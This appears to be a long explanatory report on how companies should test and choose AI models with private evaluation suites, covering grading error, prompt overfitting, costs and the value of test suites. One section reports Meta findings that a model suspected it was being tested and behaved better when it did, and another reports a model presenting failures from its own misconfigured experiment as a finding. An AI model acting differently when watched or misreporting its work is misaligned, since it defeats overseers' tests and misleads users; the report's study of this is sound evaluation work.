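Unequal error rates can be a bigger problem, because they can make one model score higher when the two are equally good. Suppose both models write good letters 83% of the time and the grader never fails a good one. If it accepts 40% of A's bad letters, perhaps because they sound confident, and only 10% of B's, A will score about 90% and B about 85%. The handlers should therefore mark letters from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. They should start with the 60 cases where the models' results differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

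### Whether the team has tuned the system to the test

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of the prompt, runs each on the 400 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if all 20 are equally good, one will come first by chance. If any two versions differ on about 60 cases, as A and B do, the winner's score will be about two and a half points too high on average. This effect could account for half of A's lead.

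Fixing failures one at a time has a similar effect. If the team adds a line about empty houses to the prompt, the kitchen-floor case will pass, but the team will learn little about whether the AI will follow the next unwritten rule.

The usual protection is to hold some cases back. The insurer could let the team work with 300 cases and keep the other 100 from anyone who writes prompts, running them only before a release. If the system passes 92% of the working cases and 80% of the held-back cases, the team has probably tuned it to the working cases. With only 100 cases held back, though, a gap of less than about eight points could be chance. The held-back set also becomes less reliable with use, because each decision based on its results reveals a little about the cases in it. Letters that handlers have corrected since the last change to the prompt make good replacements.

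Tuning can also make a comparison between models unfair. If the team developed the prompt while using model A, model B is being tested with instructions tuned to A. Before concluding that A is better, the team should spend a similar amount of time on a prompt for B and run the held-back cases again.

### What KateBench's acceptance rate left out

KateBench is an AI copyeditor, despite its name. Every, which publishes a newsletter about AI and builds AI tools, made it from about 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee. The tool suggests changes in a document, and an editor accepts or rejects each one. In August, Every's *Benchmarks Don't Know Your Job* (2026) reported that editors had accepted 85 to 90% of recent suggestions, but gave several reasons to distrust that number.

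KateBench doesn't suggest the same edits every time it runs on a document, so the acceptance rate can rise or fall when nothing has changed. Jannik Jung, the engineer responsible for the tool, has to run each version several times before calling it an improvement. The insurer can measure this variation by running model A on its cases three times and counting how many letters change from pass to fail or back. The interval for A's lead already allows for the variation, because it comes from one draft per case. But a team that only compares Monday's score with Friday's may mistake this variation for progress.

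Repeated runs also show which tasks a model does dependably. Every cites a Thinkingbox result in which the strongest coding model passed 65% of single attempts but only 25% when it had to succeed 20 times in a row. If the model had an independent 65% chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so it must do some tasks nearly every time and be unreliable on others. If the insurer's model behaves similarly, handlers can read the unreliable kinds of letter more carefully.

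The acceptance rate would have other problems even if it never varied. KateBench used to stop after 40 suggestions, so on a long essay it could discard a good edit before the editor saw it. (The limit is now 80.) More importantly, the rate doesn't count the edits Lee still has to make afterwards, so a tool that suggested only one obvious comma per essay could score 100%. If the tool makes 40 suggestions, and Lee accepts 35 and then makes another 60 changes, the acceptance rate is 88%, but the tool found only 35 of the 95 edits the piece needed.

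Every already collects the data for a better measure. According to Every's *The Case for Cloning Your Coworkers*, tracked changes record both the extra edits and the decisions on each suggestion, and an AI agent uses both to rewrite the tool's instructions. Counting the extra edits on new articles would show whether Lee's work is shrinking.

The insurer's rubric could have the same gap. It tests whether a letter is fit to send, but a letter that passes all six lines can still take a handler ten minutes to untangle. The insurer can check for this by recording how long handlers spend on letters that passed and how much of each letter they change. A's letters might pass more often and still take longer to finish.

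The ranking of models can depend on what is measured. Every also describes CentaurBench, a test of how well models help others. On five of its seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the one that most improved a weaker model's first attempt. The test paired models with models, so its results may not apply to claims handlers, but they are a reason to test the handler and the model together if they will work together.

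### Whether the model behaves differently in tests

A model can also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would with a real customer. A comparison in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, seems to favour private tests. Meta used an AI classifier to search the model's written reasoning for any sign that it suspected a test. The summary reports such suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The gap is also large in a later part of the report, which gives 17.6% and 1.0%, and the rates for the individual tests fit this second pair better.

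It is less clear whether secrecy explains the difference. Meta suggests that the model may have seen discussions of the public tests during training, but also that the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the public and internal tests contain different tasks. The highest rates, both about 36%, come from two versions of DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will deceive. Without them, the public average falls to about 9%. The internal tests deal with flattery and unclear requests, which are closer to ordinary conversation. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Meta would have to publish half of a test and see whether later models became more suspicious of that half.

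A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. On three public tests, Muse Spark did significantly better in the samples where it voiced suspicion. One of these tests calls for admitting that the question can't be answered, which the model did 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% of the time otherwise. On DeceptionBench, where suspicion was most common, the difference was not significant. Meta warns that something else could explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour. For instance, a question with an obvious trap may be easier both to recognise as a test and to answer correctly.

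The classifier could count suspicion only when the model stated it, so the true rates may be higher. The rates may also be different for the newer version of the model, which Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers.

The insurer's private cases are probably harder for the model to recognise than public ones, but they can still look like tests if the customer has a placeholder name such as Jane Sample and every letter contains a contrived trap. The best check is to have the same grader mark last week's real drafts. If the real drafts score much worse than test letters of the same kinds, either the test cases are too easy or the model treats test cases differently from real ones. Where the supplier shows the model's reasoning, the team can also search it for remarks about being tested.

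### Who inside the company should check

The team that built the letter system wants to release it, and the team will tend to overlook the same things in its tests that it overlooked in the system. Banks have had to deal with this problem for years because they use models to make decisions such as whom to lend to. Three US regulators issue guidance on how they expect banks to check these models, and on 17 April 2026 they replaced the 2011 version, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

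A summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "effective independent challenge" among the things the new framework emphasises. This means that someone who did not build the model, and has nothing to gain from its approval, looks for its flaws. The guidance covers products that banks buy from vendors as well as models they build. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

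The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". So even a large US bank won't find instructions there for validating an AI system that writes letters, but the division of labour is easy to copy.

At the insurer, the reviewer could come from internal audit or the complaints department. The reviewer needs to know how claims work, should not report to the head of the letter project, and must be able to delay a release, since otherwise it could go ahead despite their objections. They would keep the held-back cases, mark a sample of letters again, rerun the tests and compare the mix of cases with the letters the company really sends. A list of every case the team has deleted or rewritten, with the reason, is just as important. Some cases are broken and should be removed, but removing the ones a model fails is also a quick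 way to raise its score.

A small company may have nobody to spare for this, but it could ask a senior handler from another team to spend a day on it before each major release. That would still catch a badly calibrated grader or a suite made up mostly of leaks. An internal reviewer is less likely to notice a mistake the whole company makes. If everyone at the insurer misreads clause 4.2, the reviewer probably will too.

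### How many companies let the tests decide

Some companies already let AI agents change live systems on the strength of automated tests, with no person approving the change. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports results from a series of surveys on this practice by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

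The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use autonomous agents. Renascence puts the July sample at 108. The two surveys had different respondents, so the paired method that worked for the insurer's models doesn't apply. Even if all 108 July respondents were included in calculating the 75%, and both groups were random samples, the fall could be from about 7 to 31 points.

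Both surveys relied on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases also rose, from 44% to 53%, although Plumb notes that support fell within that group as well, from 88% to 61%. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools went from 31% to 59% in a single month. So many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools that quickly, which suggests that the two samples differed in other ways and that some of the apparent loss of trust may come from a change in who answered. July's figure may also have been unusually high, since in a June survey of 157 enterprises carried by Machine Learning Times, about two thirds allowed automated release or were working towards it.

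In the August survey, 61% of companies that test their AI before release said that, in the previous year, an agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This figure doesn't measure how often the tests miss problems, because a company that had trouble with one of fifty features would give the same answer as a company whose only release went wrong.

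## How to choose a model and a price from the company's own results

The insurer still has to choose between model A, which passed 88% of its test cases and costs $0.60 per draft, and model B, which passed 83% and costs $0.10. The choice depends on more than these prices, because the insurer also pays handlers to check every letter and rewrite the bad ones, and that work costs far more than either model.

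A company can draw up a shortlist of models from public results and run its own test suite on them. It then drops any model that makes too many serious errors, works out what a usable result costs with each of the others, and tries the winner on live work. It repeats the process when models or prices change.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Few companies can afford to run a private suite on every model, so public results can help them choose which ones to test. The charts that AI companies publish with a new model are a poor guide to how it compares with its newest rivals. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not tested these two models against each other, because neither was out when the other company ran its tests. Artificial Analysis tested both and ranked Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices.

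An overall index can also hide the difference a buyer cares about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering alone by 167 to 164.

Checking more leaderboards adds less than one might expect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analysed a table of 84 models and 133 public benchmarks and found that two underlying numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. The paper's method for predicting missing scores is unreliable for a model whose strengths are unlike those of any other model in the table. Such a model may be worth shortlisting even if its public scores are middling, because those scores are a weaker guide to how well it would do the company's work.

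The shortlist should include a cheap model. Dawn Song, quoted in *AI #172*, grouped Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 in the same performance cluster on Agents' Last Exam, a public benchmark built from completed professional projects. The models cost about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33 per task, respectively.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests four questions to ask before using any public score. Are the tasks older than the model's training data? How many of the passing results also passed a stricter check? Who ran the test, with what harness and on what mix of tasks? And how does the same system do on work the buyer's team has already finished? To answer the last question, the buyer has to run a private test.

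### How well public scores predict private ones

A company could skip the private test when choosing a model if public scores predicted private results closely enough, and sometimes they do. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, models' scores on the public and private parts have a correlation above 0.98 in every subject, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. One would expect this when the private questions are of the same kind as the public ones.

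*Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that choose an answer from a fixed list. Larger models tend to do better on everything, which alone could produce a high correlation, but the correlation between a public index and a set of private tests was still 0.965 after controlling for model size. The researchers' own internal tests failed to predict the private results, so an in-house test can be a worse guide than a public one.

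Public scores are less reliable when competitors can tune their systems to them. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for industrial AI agents in which teams saw their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then ran the best entries on hidden ones. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 in the planning track, where the average score fell from 54 to 43, and −0.13 in the execution track. The paper concludes that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance, but there were only 13 teams, with five different public scores among them. With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

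In another contest, described in *KohakuRAG* (2026), 43 of 66 teams scored lower on the private part of the test than on the public part, and teams with higher public scores tended to fall further. Some of this drop would happen in any contest, because teams reach the top of a public table partly by luck. A buyer should therefore expect the leader on a public benchmark to do somewhat worse than its score.

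The rankings can also change because company data differs from public benchmark data. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) tested models that make predictions from database tables and found that their public rankings did not carry over to enterprise data. Public datasets tend to be small, well balanced and mostly numerical, unlike the enterprise tables. The study did not test language models, but their public benchmarks can differ from a company's work in much the same way.

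Even a high correlation between public and private scores may not help a buyer much. Suppose the private scores of many models are spread evenly between 30% and 90%, and public scores predict them with a typical error of five points. The correlation would be about 0.96, but a buyer couldn't reliably use the public scores to tell an 88% model from an 83% one. Public scores are good for ruling out weak models but much less useful for ranking strong ones. These studies also compare tests only with other tests, so they can't show whether private scores predict a model's performance in use better than public scores do.

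### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI runs the index and also tests the same models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level it expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

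Epoch had explained its method in October, when it tested an earlier set of six models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against its own standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the rubric items Epoch would apply to an employee.

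The test is small, so the 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The result also applies only to Epoch's kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. A chip designer and a research group could reasonably choose different models.

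The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a suite drops each task once a model can do it, models will always look far from ready.

The insurer fails a letter that misses one mandatory line. If Epoch had graded as strictly, both models would presumably have scored zero and tied again. The 17 points are worth money only if an employee will finish the work, and how much they are worth depends on how long that takes. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have satisfied the easier items first, leaving the harder ones for the employee. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on output length set too low, so 22% of the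 runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Correcting the setting might take a minute, but an employee would first have to notice that the finding was false.

### Ruling out serious errors

Some errors should rule a model out however good its average score is. For the insurer, these include disclosing another customer's details and refusing a clearly valid claim. The team should set a limit on such errors before seeing the results, because it's tempting to raise the limit when a favourite model has just exceeded it.

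A model that discloses nobody's details in 400 test cases could still have a true disclosure rate as high as about 0.75%, since a model with that rate would produce 400 letters without an error about one time in twenty. If the insurer sends 20,000 of these letters a year, that could mean 150 disclosures in the drafts. So the team needs extra cases designed to provoke the error, such as files in which two customers have the same surname. These cases will show which model is more prone to the error, but not how often it would happen in ordinary letters.

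### The insurer's sum

Suppose both models pass this check. A handler's review costs $3 per draft, and redoing a failed draft costs $12. If handlers catch every failure, the cost of a usable letter is:

draft + review + (share of drafts that fail × cost of redoing one)

Model A: $0.60 + $3 + 0.12 × $12 = $5.04

Model B: $0.10 + $3 + 0.17 × $12 = $5.14

Model A is ten cents cheaper overall, even though its drafts cost six times as much. The insurer should calculate draft costs from its own test runs rather than a price list, because models use different amounts of text to do the same job.

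The insurer would reach a very different answer if it counted only what it pays for AI. The analyst firm Signal65 calculates how many tasks a model completes correctly for $100. The figure is 41 for Fable 5.1 and 1,295 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. By that measure, the insurer gets 147 good drafts for $100 from model A and 830 from model B, so B looks nearly six times better. Signal65 notes that whether a more expensive model is worth the extra money depends on what a failure costs the business.

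Each draft from A costs 50 cents more than one from B, and each failure avoided saves $12, so A is cheaper overall if its lead in pass rate is more than 0.50/12, or about 4.2 percentage points. The measured lead is five points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8, so the test doesn't settle the choice. At the low end, A would cost about 35 cents more per letter than B, and at the high end it would save about 55 cents.

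If the lead stayed at five points, the insurer would need about 8,000 cases for the interval to exclude 4.2. Paying handlers $3 to grade each draft from both models would cost about $48,000. Saving ten cents a letter on 20,000 letters a year, the insurer would take 24 years to earn that back. When two models are this close in total cost, it is usually better to pick one and stop testing.

The insurer may do better by using both models. Suppose again that A is 25 points ahead on the 100 leak cases and B is slightly ahead on the rest. On leak disputes, A costs 50 cents more but saves $3 of rewriting. Sending leaks to A and everything else to B would lower the average cost to about $4.50, less than with either model alone. The team should confirm the pattern on new leak cases first, because sorting the results in enough ways will always produce some group in which one model seems better.

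The same arithmetic applies to published results that include costs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, running each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of the 63 runs at a total cost of $75, and GLM 5.3 Flash passed 52 for $3.31. Fable's six extra passes therefore cost about $12 each. Fable would be the better buy for a company that loses more than $12 when a run fails, if the difference were similar on that company's own code.

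### When handlers miss some failures

Handlers won't catch every bad letter. If they miss a share *m* of the failures, and each bad letter that reaches a customer costs the insurer an amount *L* in complaints, compensation and extra work, the average cost of a failure is:

(1 − m) × $12 + m × L

If handlers miss one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $200, the average failure costs $30.80 instead of $12, and A becomes more than a dollar cheaper than B. The table shows this case and three others.

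| What handlers miss | Cost per letter, A | Cost per letter, B | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.04 | $5.14 | A, by $0.10 |
| 10% of failures, at $200 each | $7.30 | $8.34 | A, by $1.04 |
| 10% of failures, at $500 each | $10.90 | $13.44 | A, by $2.54 |
| 20% of A's failures and 10% of B's, at $200 each | $9.55 | $8.34 | B, by about $1.20 |

Including the cost of missed failures usually favours the more accurate model. If each missed failure costs $200, A needs a lead of only 1.6 points to be cheaper. If each costs more than about $300, A is cheaper even at the bottom of the interval, and the insurer could choose it with some confidence, although the test results haven't changed.

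But this assumes that handlers spot A's bad letters as easily as B's. In the last row of the table, A's are harder to spot, perhaps because A writes a wrongful refusal so fluently that a tired handler approves it. B is then clearly cheaper, even though it fails more often. Pass rates don't show how easily handlers spot bad letters, so the insurer has to measure that.

### Trying the winner on live work

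To find out how many failures handlers miss, the insurer can have a second handler reread a random sample of letters that have already gone out. It should do this for both models, so it could keep B in use for a month and assign each new dispute at random to A or B. If instead one team used A and another used B, a difference between the teams could look like a difference between the models.

The trial would also test the assumption that a review costs $3 whichever model wrote the draft. If a handler costs $36 an hour, $3 pays for five minutes, and A's ten-cent advantage pays for ten seconds of the handler's time. If A's letters take 15 seconds more to check, perhaps because they are longer, B is the cheaper model. A month of timed reviews could therefore help the company choose more than thousands of extra test cases would.

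Some costs will take longer to appear. A customer who is wrongly refused may not complain for months, so the insurer should avoid signing a long contract based on one good month.

### Why the choice goes out of date

The price of AI is falling so fast that a careful choice of model can be wrong within months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

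The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% per quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. A company that needs the newest abilities therefore has the most to gain from checking prices often. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) gives a lower estimate, a 5-fold to 10-fold fall per year, based on a wider range of benchmarks that included software engineering. Both estimates rely on public benchmarks, so neither measures how quickly the price of a good insurance letter is falling.

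A single release can quickly change how models compare on price and performance. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, still thought it would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. The day after Fable 5.1's release, Kryukov and Petrov had found that it matched the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, on the Rails tasks for $75 instead of $120.

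Falling prices can favour the more expensive model. If the prices of A and B both fell 13-fold, to about five cents and one cent, A would need a lead of only 0.3 points to be worth its extra cost. The whole interval lies above that, so the test results, which were inconclusive at the old prices, would favour A. The insurer's total bill would fall by only about 11%, because it would still be paying handlers to review and rewrite letters. At those prices, the insurer would have more to gain from better drafts and quicker reviews than from further price cuts.

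Repeating the test is cheap by comparison. Suppose a new model seems as good as A at 15% of the price. Running it on the 400 cases would cost $36, and having handlers grade every draft would cost another $1,200. If the new model passed as often as A, the insurer would save 51 cents a letter and recover the cost of the test in about six weeks. The insurer needs to run the test because two models with the same overall score can differ widely on one company's work, as Epoch found. It also needs contracts and software that let it switch. Satya Nadella has made the freedom to change models part of a test of whether a company controls its own AI.

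## How to judge whether the test suite is an asset

Nadella described that test in June 2026 in *Satya Nadella*, a Latent Space interview at Microsoft's developer conference. When a company with a private evaluation is using model A, whether it is in control depends on whether it can switch to model B and keep improving its score. In the same answer, he said that private evaluations may be a company's biggest intellectual property.

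For this model swap test to be fair, the company has to give B a prompt written for it. The company also has to record both the score and the staff time the switch takes. If B does nearly as well as A after two weeks of work, the company can credibly threaten to leave A. If B fails because the company's tools accept only A's format, the company has learned that those tools tie it to A.

A company can pass the swap test without owning a valuable test suite, because the test only checks whether the company is free to act on its evaluation results. A firm with twenty badly written test cases and a simple harness could switch models in an afternoon, even though its results might not be worth acting on.

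### Nadella's argument

Nadella thinks public benchmarks no longer matter much because developers can maximize their score on any of them, so each company needs its own. A model can pick up what is new about a piece of work from "just a few samples". If a company's traces leak, a few dozen examples may therefore be enough to reveal what its staff took years to learn.

A company that keeps its traces can learn from them itself. Nadella described a demonstration for the dairy cooperative Land O'Lakes in which GPT-5.5 did the work first and Microsoft collected the traces. A much smaller model then used those traces to outperform GPT-5.5. Nadella calls repeated improvement against a score "hill climbing". The private tests supply the score needed to tell whether the small model has improved.

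In another interview that month, Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella added that a firm has to keep changing its tests as new failures appear. He then made a broader claim in the essay *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, posted on X on 14 June, which describes the "new IP of the firm" as a whole learning loop that includes private tests, traces, a knowledge base and an environment for training models. He expects firms that build the loop early to gain an advantage that is hard to replicate. Otherwise, he fears, a few models will absorb the expertise of entire industries, much as outsourcing hollowed out manufacturing. This claim could be right even if the tests were the cheapest part of the loop.

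Brendan Foody of Mercor made a related prediction on the 20VC podcast episode *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026). In the passage that AI Interview Wiki quotes, he expects every Fortune 500 company to keep a "system of record" for judging AI agents across its business, and to use it to "commoditize the model layer" so that models compete with "zero switching costs".

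If Foody is right, the savings will be real but won't give anyone an advantage for long. Once enough buyers can switch freely, AI companies will have to cut prices for everybody, including firms that never wrote a test.

### Arrow's paradox and its reversal

Nadella's July essay, *The Reverse Information Paradox*, explains how a company's knowledge might leak even if nobody steals it. The marketing news site PPC Land quotes the essay at length and also quotes the 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow that inspired it.

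Arrow's paradox is a problem for people who sell information. Suppose an engineer has found a cheaper way to make glass and offers it to a manufacturer. The manufacturer can't tell what the method is worth without knowing what it is. But once the engineer explains it, the manufacturer has "in effect acquired it without cost" and has no reason to pay. Arrow gave this as one reason he thought free markets invest too little in invention. A patent partly solves the problem, because it lets the engineer explain the method and still charge for its use.

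In Nadella's version of the problem, the buyer risks giving away its knowledge. A company pays for a model with broad general knowledge but little information about how the company works. To get good results, the company has to supply documents, write detailed prompts and correct the model's mistakes. The corrections are especially revealing because each one records what an experienced employee thinks is wrong. If the provider trains on this material, its next model will be better at the company's work, and the provider will sell that model to the company's competitors too.

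The two problems are less alike than the name suggests. Arrow's manufacturer can't forget the method after hearing it, whereas an AI provider learns from a customer only if it keeps what the customer sends and uses it to improve its models. A contract can forbid that, but Nadella is right to stress how little the customer can see, which makes it hard to check whether the provider complies. PPC Land points out that the essay doesn't measure how much knowledge companies lose this way.

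Private tests solve part of Arrow's original problem, because a company with a good suite can find out what a model is worth to the company before signing a large contract. But a company trying to sell its suite would be in the engineer's position, because anyone who read enough test cases to judge them would already have much of what they were buying. So a suite is probably worth more to its owner than anyone else would pay for it.

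### What Microsoft and Mercor sell

Microsoft would profit if companies took Nadella's advice. In ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Javaid Sofi explains this with the old strategy of lowering the price of whatever customers buy alongside your product. Microsoft helped turn PCs into a commodity by licensing MS-DOS to any PC maker, and kept much of the profit in the operating system. If models become interchangeable, more of the money will go to the computing power and tools around them, which Microsoft sells through its cloud service, Azure. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the 2025 financial year. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* adds that Microsoft sells products for each step the July essay recommends.

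Microsoft also has a stake in particular models. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's reorganisation in October 2025, and it announced seven models of its own at the June conference. In an interview with Stratechery, Nadella agreed that the deepest kind of customisation was possible only with Microsoft's models. A company that customised one of them could still take its tests and traces elsewhere, but it would probably have to repeat the training.

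Sofi still thinks companies should take the advice, but proposes a harder test, which is whether they can move the whole system around the model to another cloud. A company that can change models within Azure but can't leave Azure depends on its cloud provider instead of its model supplier. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, software licensing and fees for taking data out lock customers into their cloud providers. From January 2027, EU law will ban those fees.

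Mercor works for AI developers and for the companies that buy their models. Mercor's *Your agent is only as good as your evals* offers the buyers their own test suite in under six weeks. Mercor's *Enterprise AI meets human intelligence* also offers to license a client's data to AI labs if the client opts in. A client that regards its know-how as its main asset should think carefully before agreeing, because the labs also sell models to its rivals.

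### Whether the suite improves decisions

A test is valuable only if its result would change somebody's decision. For the insurer, choosing correctly between models A and B was worth only about $2,000 a year. The same suite would save about $10,000 a year if it showed that a new model did as well as A at 15% of the price. If it prevented one release that would have sent wrongful refusals to 500 customers, at $200 each, it would save $100,000. Most of a suite's value may therefore come from preventing failures, and because those failures never happen, claims about that value are easy to exaggerate and hard to disprove.

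There is little evidence from buyers. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, mainly through interviews with executives and project leaders. In 42% of the deployments, the models were fully interchangeable. A test suite could not have helped those companies find a better model, although it could have shown them that the cheapest one would do. The paper concludes that the durable advantage is in the orchestration layer, the software that connects models with a company's data and tools. That layer is closer to Nadella's learning loop than to a set of tests.

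The study included only successful deployments and relied mostly on what the companies reported. A sample of successes can't show whether companies with private tests do better than those without, because the failed deployments may have had tests too.

Mercor's case studies are more directly about test suites, but they come from the seller. Mercor reports that it built 160 tasks for the finance company Ramp in six weeks and 200 for the coding company Cognition in five. It reports "faster model iteration" afterwards, three times as fast at Ramp and twice as fast at Cognition. This presumably means that the companies tried out changes more quickly, which doesn't show that they chose better ones. After reviewing 11 interviews, AI Interview Wiki was still looking for a buyer who could describe beating a competitor with the help of private tests.

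A company can collect some evidence of its own. Before looking at its private results, the team writes down which model it would choose based on public scores and price. It then counts how often the private results change that choice, and checks on live work whether those changes were right. If the suite hasn't changed a decision in two years, a smaller one would have been enough.

### What a rival would pay to rebuild it

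Mercor's figures also give a rough cost for a simple suite. If an expert needs a full day to write, check and revise each task, 160 tasks would cost about $120,000 in experts' pay at $95 an hour, which Foody gave as Mercor's median rate, plus whatever Mercor charges on top. A large competitor could easily afford that.

A bigger suite also protects its owner less than one might expect. Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019) that advantages from data often shrink as the collection grows, because new examples that differ from the old ones become harder to find and each adds less. Ordinary test cases also add less as they accumulate. A company with 1,600 of them can measure the gap between two models only twice as precisely as a rival with 400. Nadella's remark about small samples supports this, because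 if a model can learn what matters from a few dozen examples, a rival may need only a few dozen of its own.

The argument is weaker for rare cases. The extra 1,200 may include tests for a dozen failures that each lost the company a client or led to a lawsuit before anyone thought to test for them. A rival can't easily hire an expert to write those tests, because the expert may never have seen such failures.

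How much a rival would gain from the list depends on how similar the two businesses are. Insurers that sell nearly the same home policy need nearly the same tests, and each can write most of them from its own files. If their policies differ a lot, one insurer's rubrics would give the other wrong answers. A rival would gain the most if it does the same work but hasn't yet made the same mistakes, such as a new entrant. An established company should worry less about revealing its hundreds of routine cases than about revealing the few it learned from expensive failures.

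### How fast it loses value

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The change is easier to project as odds. At 2.5%, an agent succeeds once for every 39 failures, and at 41.3% it succeeds about seven times for every ten failures. The odds rose about 27-fold in 13 months. At that rate, the best score would pass 90% in about ten more months. Progress may not be so regular, but a test on which every model did very badly in October 2025 could be nearly useless for separating the best ones by late 2027. A company's own tests may reach that point sooner, since many of them start with tasks that current models already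 complete most of the time.

A saturated test can still show whether a much cheaper model is good enough, and it can catch changes to the harness that break something that used to work. But the company will need harder cases to tell whether the newest model is worth a higher price.

In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Foody (2025) expects that models will be able to saturate any evaluation, and argues that building an evaluation can turn the recurring cost of a workflow into a one-time cost. That is plausible for work that stays the same, but an insurer that rewrites its policies every year would have to pay to rebuild part of the suite each time.

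Rubrics usually last longer than the tasks they grade. However capable the model is, the insurer will want to ask for evidence in its letters before refusing a customer who was away. That requirement goes out of date only when the policy, the law or the company's view of fairness changes. Procedures may last longer still. A company that routinely turns handlers' corrections into test cases and has experts grade drafts blind can replace saturated tasks within weeks.

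Nadella told Stratechery that each day's failures should change the benchmark. The advice is sound, but it makes the tests look less like property. A rival that copied the suite today would have an ageing set of tasks by next year unless it also had people to update it. The owner would have the same problem if it stopped adding to the suite.

### Whether the real asset is the experts or the traces

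A company's experts are worth more than its test cases, judging by what would happen if it lost one or the other. If it lost the tests but kept the experts, it could have a working suite again in a couple of months, assuming Mercor's account of its own speed is right. If it kept the tests but the experts left, the suite would work until a case came up that no rubric covered, and then nobody would know the right answer.

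The subtitle of Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* calls "knowing what good looks like" the scarcest resource. A test suite contains only the part of this knowledge that experts have managed to explain, and some experts hold back because they fear for their jobs. According to the education blog e-Literate, a more basic difficulty is that people are often unaware of what they know, so they couldn't explain it even if they were willing. Its author finds it loosely plausible that AI could recover some of this knowledge from documents, messages and prompts.

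If so, the traces may be harder to replace than the tests. In the Land O'Lakes demonstration, the small model learned from traces, and the tests only measured the result. A rival can commission 160 tasks in six weeks, but not five years of its competitor's corrections. Traces include rushed work, though, so a company needs tests to find out whether a model that learned from them has improved or merely learned to copy the staff's mistakes.

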